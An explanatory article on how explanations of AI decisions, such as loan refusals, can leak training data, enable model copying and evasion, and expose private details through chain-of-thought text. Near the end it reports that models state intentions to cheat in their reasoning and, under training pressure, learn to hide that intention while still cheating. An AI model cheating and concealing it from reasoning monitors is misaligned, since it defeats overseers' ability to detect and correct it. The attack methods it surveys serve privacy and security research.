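# When Explaining AI Decisions Conflicts with Security, Privacy and Fairness

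## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and what can it conflict with?

An explanation of an AI decision is information that lets a person understand why a system gave a particular output, or how the system works in general. Banks, insurers, tax offices and welfare agencies use AI systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, what a policy costs and which claims to investigate. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past records instead of following rules that someone wrote down. The resulting model can contain millions of interacting numbers, and even its developers may be unable to explain in ordinary words why one person was approved and another rejected.

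The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2026), the UK's data protection regulator, reported in an impact assessment that only 1% of UK businesses and 10% of large organisations used automated decision-making in 2024. Public bodies already use automated decision-making to check welfare eligibility and detect fraud. About 91% of UK adults are concerned that computers could make important decisions without human input.

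In many places, people have some legal claim to an explanation of such decisions, though lawyers disagree about how far it extends. But an explanation can expose other people's data, help a competitor copy the model, or show a fraudster what to avoid. A reassuring explanation can also hide the fact that a model treats some groups badly.

### One refusal, five explanations

Take a lender whose model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay. The lender refuses anyone above 20%. One applicant earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000, missed two card payments last year and has lived at the same address for nine years. The model's estimate is 27%, so the lender refuses. (The case and its figures are invented.)

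A feature attribution measures how much each input moved the output. Here it might start from the average applicant, with an estimated risk of 12%, and divide the 15-point difference among the inputs: the income adds 8 points, the missed payments add 6 and the debt adds 3, while the stable address subtracts 2. SHAP, a popular method, calculates these numbers by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging how much the estimate changes when each one is added, though in practice it usually approximates that average. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model on them, and fits a much simpler model to the results.

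Both are post-hoc explanations, meaning they are produced after the fact for a model too complex to read directly. Such an explanation may not match what the model does, and how closely it matches is called its fidelity. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, lists these weaknesses: an attribution may misstate what drove the decision, small changes to the input can produce a very different attribution, and there is no agreed measure for checking whether an attribution is correct.

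A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. If *x* is the applicant's record and *f* the model, the explanation is the record *x′* closest to *x* for which *f(x′)* is an approval. Someone can find *x′* without understanding how *f* works internally, but must first decide what "closest" means, since a £15,000 rise and a cleared debt are not measured in the same units. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals and taking account of what the person can change. They also allow for changes that go together, as when a higher income comes with a new career.

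The lender can give the applicant a readable rule if it uses an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow. The applicant might then learn that the lender refuses anyone who missed more than one payment in the past year and owes more than a third of their annual income. This rule is the model itself, so its fidelity is not in doubt. But a model has to be small for a person to follow it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules at once, and many modern models add up the votes of hundreds of decision trees.

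The lender could also describe in general terms what data it collects, which inputs matter most across all applicants, how it tested the model and who reviews complaints. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance for organisations that use AI, distinguishes "process-based" explanations, which cover how an organisation designed and governs its system, from "outcome-based" explanations, which cover a particular decision. The lender's general description would be mostly process-based, so it would not tell this applicant why the lender turned them down.

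Suppose, finally, that the lender gives the file to a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots. Many such models produce a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. The model might write that the income is modest for the sum requested, that two missed payments suggest strain, and that refusal is safer. This reads more like a reason than a column of numbers does, but the model generates this text too, and the points in it may not be the ones that determined the answer. Language models also choose each word partly at random, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, so a second run on the same file can give a different result.

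### Who wants to know

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can help the affected person understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change for a better result next time. These aims require different information. If one of the two missed payments belonged to a stranger with a similar name, the applicant needs to see the input data to contest the refusal. A counterfactual about income would be true but wouldn't help with that. An applicant who accepts the refusal and plans to reapply would probably find the counterfactual most useful.

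The lender's staff need explanations for other purposes. Loan officers have to pass reasons on to customers, while developers look for errors before they cause losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour as a whole. Customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, model validators and regulators mostly want global ones. For example, an auditor checking for discrimination would learn little from a single refusal letter, even a clear one.

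The public, including journalists and campaigners, may want to know whether an institution should be using the system at all. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, argued that any call for transparency has to specify both what an institution should disclose and to whom. The institution could disclose how it collects data, how it builds the model or how it uses the model in decisions, and it could disclose this to an oversight body, the affected individual or everybody. Much of the argument about explanation concerns which of these combinations to allow.

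### Security, privacy, fairness and bias

Security is a system's ability to keep working as its operator intends when someone tries to steal, deceive or corrupt it. A rival might rebuild the lender's model from its answers or explanations, which is called model extraction. A criminal might instead search for a false application that the model approves, or add falsified records to the data it learns from.

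Privacy is a matter of who gets to learn what about a person. Both the applicant's privacy and that of the past borrowers whose records the lender used to train the model are at stake. Membership inference means working out whether a person's record was in that training data. If the lender trained a model only on people who had defaulted, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they had defaulted.

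The main technical defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an organisation releases. In the strict version, if the organisation runs the same procedure with and without one borrower's record, the probability of any given result may differ by at most a factor of *e*^ε, a difference of about 10% when ε is 0.1. Designers usually meet the limit by adding random noise. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, object that this covers only part of what people mean by privacy. It does not settle whether the lender should have collected the data.

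Group fairness compares statistics between groups, usually protected groups, whose members share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy affect one another, describes the common versions. Statistical parity requires the lender to approve the same share of men and women. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the men and women who would repay, and equalised odds also requires equal approval rates among those who would not. Individual fairness instead requires the lender to treat similar applicants similarly, whatever their group.

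Bias here means a systematic disadvantage to some people or groups that the system creates or reproduces. De Laat describes several ways it can arise. Past loan officers may have marked good applicants as bad out of prejudice, or the records for one group may be sparse or full of errors. The lender may also use a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, such as a postcode. Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data leaves the proxies in place. In 2019 customers and journalists alleged that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than men with similar or worse finances. Its algorithm did not use gender as an input, but Ferry and colleagues note that correlated inputs could still have introduced differences.

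### Three ways to conflict

Nearly all of these difficulties arise only when a lender wants to tell good risks from bad. A model that refused everybody would avoid them, but it would be useless. Ferry and colleagues observe that a model that always gives the same answer treats all groups alike, can be explained in one sentence and leaks nothing about its training data.

Jenna Burrell's early paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, the public's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how machine learning works at scale and how people reason. Publishing the model addresses secrecy but does very little about the other two. De Laat then examined four objections to full transparency. Disclosure may leak private data, help people game the system and take away companies' competitive edge, and the model may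 be so hard to interpret that readers gain little anyway. De Laat concluded that oversight bodies should see everything, that affected people should get an explanation of the decision about them, and that the wider public should normally be excluded.

In three of those four objections, disclosure itself causes the harm. Gaming means changing what a system measures to get a better decision, without changing what the system is meant to detect. Suppose the lender's model counts the use of credit cards against applicants. An applicant who learns this can cancel their cards without becoming more likely to repay. Paying off a debt is different, because it may reduce the risk of default. The ICO's *Benefits and risks*, guidance now under review after a change in the law, treats gaming as a stronger reason to withhold information in fraud detection than in most other settings. It advises organisations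 to be open by default and to document their reasons for withholding anything.

Each kind of explanation carries its own exposure.

| Kind of explanation | What the refused applicant learns | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How many points each input added or removed | Past borrowers' privacy; the model, which a rival may copy |
| Counterfactual | A change that would have brought approval | The line between approval and refusal, which helps both copying and gaming |
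| Readable rule | The exact test the applicant failed | Trade secrets; gaming; traces of the training records in the rule |
| General description | What the lender does with everyone | Little in lending; more in fraud control, if it names the warning signs |
| Chain of thought | A written line of reasoning | Confidential details repeated from the file; misplaced trust if the text is wrong about the cause |

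Harms from disclosure depend on who receives the explanation, so the lender can reduce them by showing less, or by showing the sensitive part only to a regulator. Limiting disclosure doesn't help when the methods themselves conflict. A simplified model treats alike some applicants whom a more detailed model would distinguish, which can reduce fairness as well as accuracy. Noise added for privacy can degrade explanations. Ferry and colleagues describe experiments on image-recognition models trained with differential privacy, in which the explanations were maps highlighting the parts of a picture that mattered. As the privacy limit tightened, the highlighted regions accounted less well for the model's decisions. Showing the maps only to a regulator would not improve them.

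Better engineering and more data both help reduce these conflicts. Ferry and colleagues report a mathematical bound on how much fairness a model can lose through differential privacy, and the bound shrinks as the training set grows. Small groups benefit least. The noise needed to protect them can hide a proxy that an explanation should have revealed.

Some goals cannot all be met, no matter what anyone discloses. Datta and colleagues count more than 21 technical definitions of fairness, and only a perfect model or a trivial one can satisfy the main families of them together. Fairness and privacy can be incompatible in a similar way. Under strict differential privacy, any model the lender could obtain from one set of records must also be possible from any other set. This is because changing one record at a time can turn the first set into the second, and no single change may make a possible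 result impossible. Suppose the lender also guarantees that its procedure will produce only models that are fair on the records at hand. Any model that distinguishes between applicants is unfair on some possible set of records, so the procedure cannot produce it from that set. Differential privacy then means that the procedure cannot produce it from any set, which leaves only the constant model.

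The impossibility result depends on the word "only" in that promise. Ferry and colleagues point to methods that provide differential privacy, with some loss of accuracy, if the lender accepts a model that is approximately fair with high probability. An impossibility theorem may therefore rule out a guarantee but still allow an acceptable compromise, so it is worth checking whether a given theorem rules out the compromise as well.

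Datta and colleagues sort tensions into those within one value, those between values, and those between a technical definition and the setting where people use it. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes that the tensions share one cause: each goal requires a model's behaviour to stay stable under some set of changes, and these requirements can be incompatible. It argues that models of cause and effect could soften or resolve many of the trade-offs. This account fits conflicts between fairness and privacy well, but it seems to fit a leaked trade secret less well, because the model behaves exactly as before and the harm comes from what a competitor now knows.

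The goals sometimes support each other. The survey by Ferry and colleagues, which mainly covers work up to early 2024, lists examples of this as well as conflicts. Fairness constraints sometimes limit a model's complexity, which makes it easier to read. Individual fairness and differential privacy are mathematically related, since the first requires similar results for similar people and the second requires similar results from similar databases, and designers have used tools from differential privacy to achieve individual fairness. Interpretable models also make audits easier. If the lender's rule list includes a postcode, an auditor can see it and ask why.

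## Can an explanation reveal personal data?

An explanation of a loan refusal can reveal data about the past borrowers whose records the lender used to train its model, and about the applicant who receives it. Researchers have demonstrated both in experiments. It is less certain how often an attacker would succeed against a real lender, because results vary widely with the model, the data and what the attacker already knows.

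### Guessing who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the model's training data. The attack is possible because models usually fit their training records better than new ones, a tendency called overfitting. Near a training record, the model's output is often so close to certainty that small changes to the inputs hardly affect it. The gradient, a common feature attribution, gives a number for each input that measures how fast the output changes as that input changes. For a training record, most of these numbers are close to zero, so their variance is low. A record that was not in the training data is more likely to lie near the line between approval and refusal, where some of the numbers can be large and their variance is higher.

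*Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) shows the effect in a model with a single adjustable number, θ. The model is *f(x)* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θx)), and it is trained on two points, *x* = −1 with the label 0 and *x* = 1 with the label 1. After one pass through the data, the gradient is about 0.06 both at the training point *x* = 1 and at *x* = ½, which was not in the data. After 1,000 passes, it is 0.0070 at *x* = 1 and 0.2060 at *x* = ½. Someone who guessed that a point was in the training data whenever its gradient was below 0.05 would then be right about both points.

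A real attacker has to find the cutoff. They can use records whose membership they already know, or train "shadow" models, which are stand-ins built on similar data that the attacker controls. They choose the cutoff that best separates members from non-members, then apply it to the person they are targeting.

Shokri and colleagues tried this on the shopping histories of about 197,000 customers, each described by 600 yes-or-no features. They trained the target model on 10,000 records and tested the attack on 6,000. The attacks were right at most about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Summing the absolute values of the gradient's entries worked almost as well as feeding the whole explanation to a neural network. LRP and DeepLIFT, two methods that trace a prediction back through the network's layers, leaked less than the plain gradient.

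The same team's *Exploiting Transparency Measures for Membership Inference* (2020) extended the tests to other data, including hospital records and images, and found that the attacks' accuracy rose roughly in line with overfitting. On the Adult dataset, where the model hardly overfitted, no attack beat guessing. The gradient also gave no significant advantage to an attacker who could already see the model's probability for every possible answer. A lender that publishes precise risk estimates may therefore reveal little more about membership by adding an attribution.

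Many later experiments do not isolate that extra leakage. In *SoK*, a review of 25 attack studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that experiments should compare the same attacker with and without the explanation. Liu and colleagues, for example, used attributions to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measured how the model's confidence fell. Their attack was much stronger than earlier ones, but a version that used no explanations also improved substantially.

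Newer attacks have nonetheless weakened the case that some explanations are safe. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) introduced two attacks that were significantly more successful than existing ones on attributions from image models. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods at their default settings on three image datasets. Using only the explanation, without the predicted label or the model's confidence, they measured up to 74.9% more leakage than Liu and colleagues had reported.

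### The distance to a different decision

Counterfactual explanations leak membership through a simpler quantity, the distance between a person's record and the suggested alternative. Training tends to push the line between approval and refusal away from the training records, so a past borrower's record may need a larger change to cross it than a stranger's would. The attacker compares the distance with a cutoff.

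Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel developed this attack in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2023). Oksuz and colleagues report that, on a dataset of home-equity credit applications, the strongest version of the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 67.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With the cutoff set to wrongly identify only 1% of non-members as members, the attack correctly identified 5.13% of members. In several tests on other datasets, the attack performed close to chance.

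The risk those rates imply for a real borrower depends on what share of the people tested were in the data. If the attacker tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the attack would flag 513 members and 100 non-members, so about 84% of the people flagged would be members. With 990,000 non-members instead, it would wrongly flag 9,900 of them, and only about 5% of the people flagged would be members. An attacker with a short list of likely members is therefore much more dangerous than one who tests everyone in a city.

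*Explanations Leak* (2026) found a larger effect with recordings of brain activity, where adding counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the work that the attacker has to do. Earlier attacks that used only the model's decision had to query the model repeatedly for each person, or build substitute models from large amounts of data. *XposedMIA* calibrates the cutoff once, on as few as 30 records of known membership, and then needs one query per person. Its best success rate was 0.95.

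Although Shokri and colleagues had found no useful membership signal in LIME, Hamdache and colleagues also made it leak membership information. They use the simple model that LIME fits to estimate how far the record lies from the point where the decision would change, rather than looking at how LIME's scores vary from input to input.

This is close to what a lender's online service might expose, but the attacker still needs the person's full record, some known members and non-members from similar data, and permission to submit other people's records. The figure of 0.95 is also a best case. An attack with a high average score can still identify few members when it must rarely mislabel non-members as members. Liu and colleagues' attack ranked members above non-members more than 91% of the time in one set of image tests, but found only 2.2% to 3.7% of members when the false positive rate was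 0.1%.

### Explanations that contain real records

Some explanations reveal training records directly. A record-based explanation lists the training records that most influenced a decision. A record's influence is an estimate of how much the prediction would change if the developer removed that record and retrained the model. A record usually has a strong influence on the prediction about itself, so an attacker can submit someone's record and check whether the explanation lists it.

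Shokri and colleagues tested this on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. When each explanation listed one record, 34% of the training patients appeared in their own explanations. With five records the share was 64%, and with ten it was more than three-quarters.

The team also tried to recover records they did not already have. With random inputs, they recovered only about 3% of the hospital data after 1,000 queries that each returned ten records. Realistic patient records worked far better as inputs, until the queries began to return the same training cases repeatedly.

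A counterfactual can expose someone in a similar way if the lender takes it from a real customer. Suppose the refused applicant learns that the lender approved a 58-year-old vet in the same small town who earns £46,000 and owes £9,000. The explanation contains no name, but if the town has only one vet of that age, the applicant now knows that person's income and debt. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens called this an explanation linkage attack in *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), because the attacker links the record to facts available elsewhere.

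Their remedy is *k*-anonymity, which makes the identifying details vague enough to fit at least *k* people. The lender might describe "a professional aged 50 to 65 in the county". A vaguer description is less useful as advice, since the model might still refuse some of the people it covers. It can also fail to protect them, because if all *k* people had defaulted, knowing that someone was among them would reveal that person's default.

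Inventing the counterfactual avoids copying a customer's record, though the distance to it can still leak membership.

### What a readable model remembers

An interpretable model can reveal information about its training data even if nobody queries it. Suppose the lender publishes a small decision tree with the number of past borrowers at the end of each branch. One branch shows that all nine borrowers who missed more than one payment and owed more than a third of their income defaulted. Anyone who knows that a neighbour was in the data and fits that description can tell that the neighbour defaulted.

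The tree rules out every dataset that would give different counts, even though it does not list the nine records. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues used this in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2024) to measure leakage by how much uncertainty about the training records remains once a person has seen the model. They compared trees and rule lists built one step at a time with ones chosen by searching for the best overall model. At the same accuracy, the models chosen by search were often smaller and leaked less.

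Publishing a simplified copy of a complex model isn't necessarily safer than letting people query the original. In experiments by Naretto and colleagues, which Oksuz and colleagues review, such copies could reveal more about whose data was used in training than the models they imitated did. Once others have downloaded the copy, the lender can't take it back or limit how often they query it.

### Who is most exposed

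A model can learn the general pattern for common kinds of people but may partly memorise the records of unusual ones. In the hospital experiment, children under ten made up less than 0.1% of the patients. When each explanation listed one record, 67% of these children had their own record appear in their explanation, about twice the overall rate. When it listed five, all of them did. Differences by ethnicity were smaller and less consistent. With ten records, the shares were 81% for African American patients, 77% for white patients and 76% for Hispanic patients.

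The results for attributions were mixed. In the shopping data, Shokri and colleagues' attacks were most accurate on small classes, but accuracy was only weakly related to class size overall. The attacks were less accurate on records far from the rest of the data, because they labelled most of these records as members whether or not they were. The evidence that outliers are more exposed is therefore strongest for explanations that return real records.

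Later studies nevertheless repeatedly found greater leakage from outliers and from records that a model has difficulty fitting. Oksuz and colleagues warn that an average success rate can hide the risk to these people. Ma and colleagues, for instance, attacked only records they expected to be vulnerable, which made their guesses more reliable but excluded most people.

Requiring a model to treat groups more equally can widen the differences in their privacy risk. Ferry and colleagues describe experiments in which fairness requirements raised this risk most for disadvantaged groups. The requirements made the model fit those groups more closely, and each record in a small group has more effect on the result.

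### Limiting the leak with differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a ceiling on all of these attacks against the training data. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure that produces whatever the lender releases. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

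and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. The strict version sets δ to zero, while looser versions use a small δ to allow for cases in which the main limit fails.

The formula limits membership inference directly. If *S* is the set of all results that would lead an attacker to say "member", the share of members the attacker correctly identifies is at most *e*^ε times the share of non-members wrongly labelled as members, plus δ. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most 2.7% of members, about half the share that Pawelczyk and colleagues identified in the credit data. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.1%. With ε = 8, it is above 99.9%, so the guarantee rules out almost no attack, although an actual attack may identify far fewer members.

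The lender can apply the limit while it trains the model. The usual method caps how much each record may contribute to each adjustment of the model, then adds random noise. The same limit then applies to anything computed only from the finished model, including explanations. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2022) points out that some explanation methods also use a separate set of real records to see how the model behaves on cases similar to the applicant's, and that training the model privately does not protect those records.

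Patel and colleagues therefore add noise while fitting the explanation itself. Each new explanation that draws on the same records uses up some of the privacy allowance. In the simplest accounting, 100 explanations at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 10. Their method uses less of the allowance by reusing earlier private explanations where it can and by looking for the smallest amount that still gives an accurate result.

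How much accuracy an explanation loses to privacy protection depends heavily on the number of similar records. Suppose the lender wants to publish the average effect of income on risk for a group of borrowers, and caps each person's figure between −10 and +10 points. In a group of 1,000, changing one record can move the average by at most 0.02 points. With ε = 0.5, the standard method would add noise of about 0.04 points, which is negligible. In a group of ten, the noise would be about 4 points, enough to hide many real effects. Ferry and colleagues report the same pattern in experiments, with private explanations being worse or needing a looser privacy limit when data was sparse.

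In experiments on larger datasets, Liu and colleagues also found that practical settings for private training reduced membership inference but could substantially damage both the model's accuracy and its explanations. Private training can also move the line between approval and refusal, which makes the changes that counterfactuals suggest less practical for applicants.

Less demanding defences get better test results but offer no such guarantee. Ben Hmida and colleagues capped extreme attribution values, hid some of the others and added a measured amount of noise. Against a known attack on image models, this cut membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. An attacker who adapts to the defence might do better, for example by requesting many noisy explanations and averaging them.

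### The record being explained

Private training does not protect the refused applicant, because their record was never in the training data. An explanation report can disclose that record to anyone who obtains a copy, even if the report shows only attribution scores.

The calculation is easiest to follow for a model that adds up weighted inputs, where the SHAP score for an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose each £1,000 of income below an average of £34,000 adds 2 points of risk. If the report shows that income added 8 points, the applicant earns £30,000, which is £4,000 below average. Toma and Kikuchi proved that inputs can be recovered exactly for linear regression when the scores are exact.

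The same attack on complex models has to be statistical. Luo and colleagues first submitted inputs to learn how input values map to scores, then used another customer's report to estimate that person's data. They demonstrated this on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The easiest inputs to recover were those that most influenced the model's output, which are the ones an explanation is meant to show.

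Attributions can reveal things that the applicant never told the lender. In a study by Duddu and Boutet, which Oksuz and colleagues review, an attacker inferred sensitive attributes such as race or sex from explanations, even after the researchers had removed those attributes from the data. Proxies among the remaining inputs left a recognisable pattern in the attribution scores. A lender should therefore protect an explanation report as carefully as the application form, by limiting who can open it and how long it is kept.

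Language models can reveal personal data more directly, because their chain of thought can repeat what is in an applicant's file. For example, if a bank statement shows payments to a fertility clinic, the model might mention them in its reasoning but leave them out of its final answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning would still see them, including staff who only needed the decision.

In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), Green, Gubri and colleagues tested models acting as personal assistants with access to users' private information. The reasoning text often contained sensitive details, and the models accidentally included some of these in their answers. Attackers could also extract the details by planting instructions in material that the model read. When the researchers made the models reason for longer, the final answers became more cautious, but the reasoning text exposed more private information.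 Telling a model to be discreet in its answer is therefore not enough if other people can read its reasoning.

The studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed mostly cover tables and images, and there is much less evidence about explanations in text. But anyone with access to a log can read a clinic's name in it without a statistical attack. The lender can remove details irrelevant to the loan before giving the file to the model, and store the reasoning text under the same restrictions as the file.

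## Can an explanation help someone copy or attack the model?

An explanation can reveal the model as well as the data behind it. For a simple model, one counterfactual can be enough. Suppose a lender looks only at an applicant's annual income, *a*, and debt, *b*, both in units of £10,000, and approves anyone for whom 2*a* − *b* is at least 3. It keeps this rule secret. An applicant who earns £10,000 and owes £20,000 is at the point (1, 2) and scores 0. The lender refuses the loan and adds that the nearest record it would have approved is (2.2, 1.4), an income of £22,000 and a debt of £14,000.

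Between the two points, income rises by 1.2 and debt falls by 0.6. The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, so these changes are in the same proportion as the rule's weights. The applicant can therefore write the score as 1.2*a* − 0.6*b*. The second point lies exactly on the line between approval and refusal, so the pass mark is its score, 1.2 × 2.2 − 0.6 × 1.4 = 1.8. Dividing everything by 0.6 gives 2*a* − *b* ≥ 3, which is the lender's rule. The applicant needed to know only that the rule was a weighted sum and how the lender measured distance.

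*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual reveals a weighted sum, however many inputs it has, if the lender uses a smooth measure of distance, such as the straight-line distance above. The result also covers logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve.

Other distance measures reveal less about the rule. If the lender measures distance by adding up the changes to each input, the nearest approval for the same applicant is (2.5, 2), an income of £25,000 with the debt unchanged. The applicant learns that a pound of income counts for at least as much as a pound of debt, but not how much more. Otto and colleagues show that copying a rule with *p* inputs then takes *p* + 1 counterfactuals, or 31 for a rule with 30 inputs. The number of queries doubles if the lender gives "robust"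 counterfactuals, which include a safety margin so that a small change in circumstances does not undo the approval. All these results assume that the lender calculates the nearest point exactly and that inputs can take any value, but a count of missed payments must be a whole number.

Lenders also tend to explain refusals but not approvals. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, calculated how this affects a copier who submits random records. If the lender refuses 30% of all possible records, the copier has a 30% chance of learning a weighted-sum rule from one random query and a 97% chance from ten.

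### Copying more complex models

A neural network has no fixed weight for each input that one explanation could reveal, because the effect of income, for example, can differ from one applicant to the next. Explanations still reduce the number of queries needed to copy the network. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed why for gradient attributions in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query is enough to copy it.

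They then analysed a network with *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *h* units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The network then combines the units' outputs using a second set of weights. As long as the same units stay active, the network behaves like a plain weighted sum and its gradient does not change. If the gradient jumps as the copier moves along a straight line through the possible inputs, a unit has switched on or off, and the jump gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. The copier can find each jump by repeatedly halving the stretch of line that contains it, and then solve a set of equations for the signs.

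This takes at most on the order of *h* log *h* queries, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, the copier needs at least on the order of *dh* queries, because the network has about *dh* weights and an ordinary answer is one number. A gradient contains *d* numbers, so using gradients reduces the number of queries by roughly a factor of *d*. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and requires that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights.

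For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. With a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only predictions. With two much larger networks that classify photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered inputs, which shows people more clearly what mattered to the decision, made practically no difference to the copying.

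Copying a large network can still take millions of queries. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Miura and colleagues in which the attacker has no real images and must generate them. Gradients cut the queries needed to reach 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, but most services would still notice that many. Smoothed gradients helped less when the images were harder to classify.

SHAP and LIME scores help less directly with copying a model, by showing which inputs to vary in the next query. Oksuz and colleagues review an earlier attack that used 100 queries to produce a close copy of a logistic regression model trained on breast cancer data. The method failed on images, where a score for each pixel is too little help in choosing what to try next.

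Counterfactuals are more useful because each one lies close to where the decision changes. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, submitted records to a neural network and trained a copy on the decisions and counterfactuals it returned. They measured fidelity as the share of test records on which the copy and the original agreed. With 1,000 queries, fidelity was about 94% on US census records, 93% on criminal records from Florida and 98% on Taiwanese credit card accounts. Knowing the design of the original network gave the copier no significant advantage. Knowing what realistic records look like helped more, since fidelity on the census data fell to about 85% when the submitted records were randomly generated.

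Aïvodji and colleagues compared these results with a copy trained on predictions alone, which reached only 81% on the census data after 8,059 queries. The comparison probably overstates how much the counterfactuals helped. The copy trained on predictions was right about people's incomes 76% of the time, about what it would have scored by always giving the more common answer, so better training might have closed part of the gap.

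Dissanayake and Dutta improved the attack by marking counterfactuals as borderline cases rather than ordinary approved applicants. Training pushes the decision line away from the examples, so a copy trained on counterfactuals marked as ordinary approvals puts the line in the wrong place. With 400 queries and explanations only for refusals, their method reached 94% to 99% fidelity on four datasets, compared with 89% to 92% for the earlier method.

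They also proved that the right-angle property in the lender example holds for any smooth decision boundary. Each nearest counterfactual therefore reveals a small flat piece of the boundary, and the copier can assemble the pieces. If the region of approved records has no dents or holes, the copy's error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*d*−1)), where *n* is the number of queries and *d* is the number of inputs. Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three inputs, but about 1,000 times as many with 21. A model with many inputs should therefore be harder to copy, though by less than the formula suggests, because the error fell faster in the team's own tests.

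*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) gives a method that recovers a decision tree exactly. The maximum number of queries it needs grows with the product of the number of cut-off values for each input. If a tree splits income at four values and debt at three, the product is 12. With ten inputs and three cut-offs each, it is about 59,000, although a real attack may need far fewer queries than the maximum.

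Copying isn't always hostile. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applicants could pool their explanations to build a copy of the model, then use it to check their chances before they apply. Checking first would help some credit card applicants, because applying can itself lower a person's credit score.

### From copying to evasion

Aïvodji and colleagues distinguish people who copy a model to make their own product from those who copy it to study the original before attacking it. Someone with a faithful copy can test false applications on it without the lender's fraud team seeing them. The copy can also be a starting point for the attacks on personal data described earlier.

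Explanations can directly help an attacker evade a model, because an attribution indicates which inputs a decision is most sensitive to. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024 and found attacks that use explanations to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Some of these attacks also keep the explanation looking normal, so an employee who checks it as a safeguard might see nothing unusual. Developers use the same explanations to find and repair such weaknesses, which is a reason to limit who sees the most detailed ones rather than remove them.

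### Why AI companies hide reasoning text

The largest current dispute about explanations and copying concerns language models. A rival can train its own model on the steps in another model's chain of thought. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1, a model that can produce a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI hid the original chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the announcement's three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train on reasoning it had paid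 to develop.

The monitoring argument is that if customers could read the raw text, OpenAI would have to train the model to keep it polite and within company policy, which could make the text less informative to the company itself. OpenAI later reported that models often state in their reasoning that they intend to cheat on a task, and that strong training pressure on this text can teach them to hide the intention while still cheating. Some commentators nevertheless suspected that competition was the main motive for hiding the text.

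Other companies made similar choices. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's essay from August 2026, describes hidden reasoning as the usual practice for closed models, which customers can use only through the company's service. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show their reasoning in full. The essay also mentions research that recovered hidden reasoning from closed models, so hiding it does not always work.

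Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account of copying by rivals. The company said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

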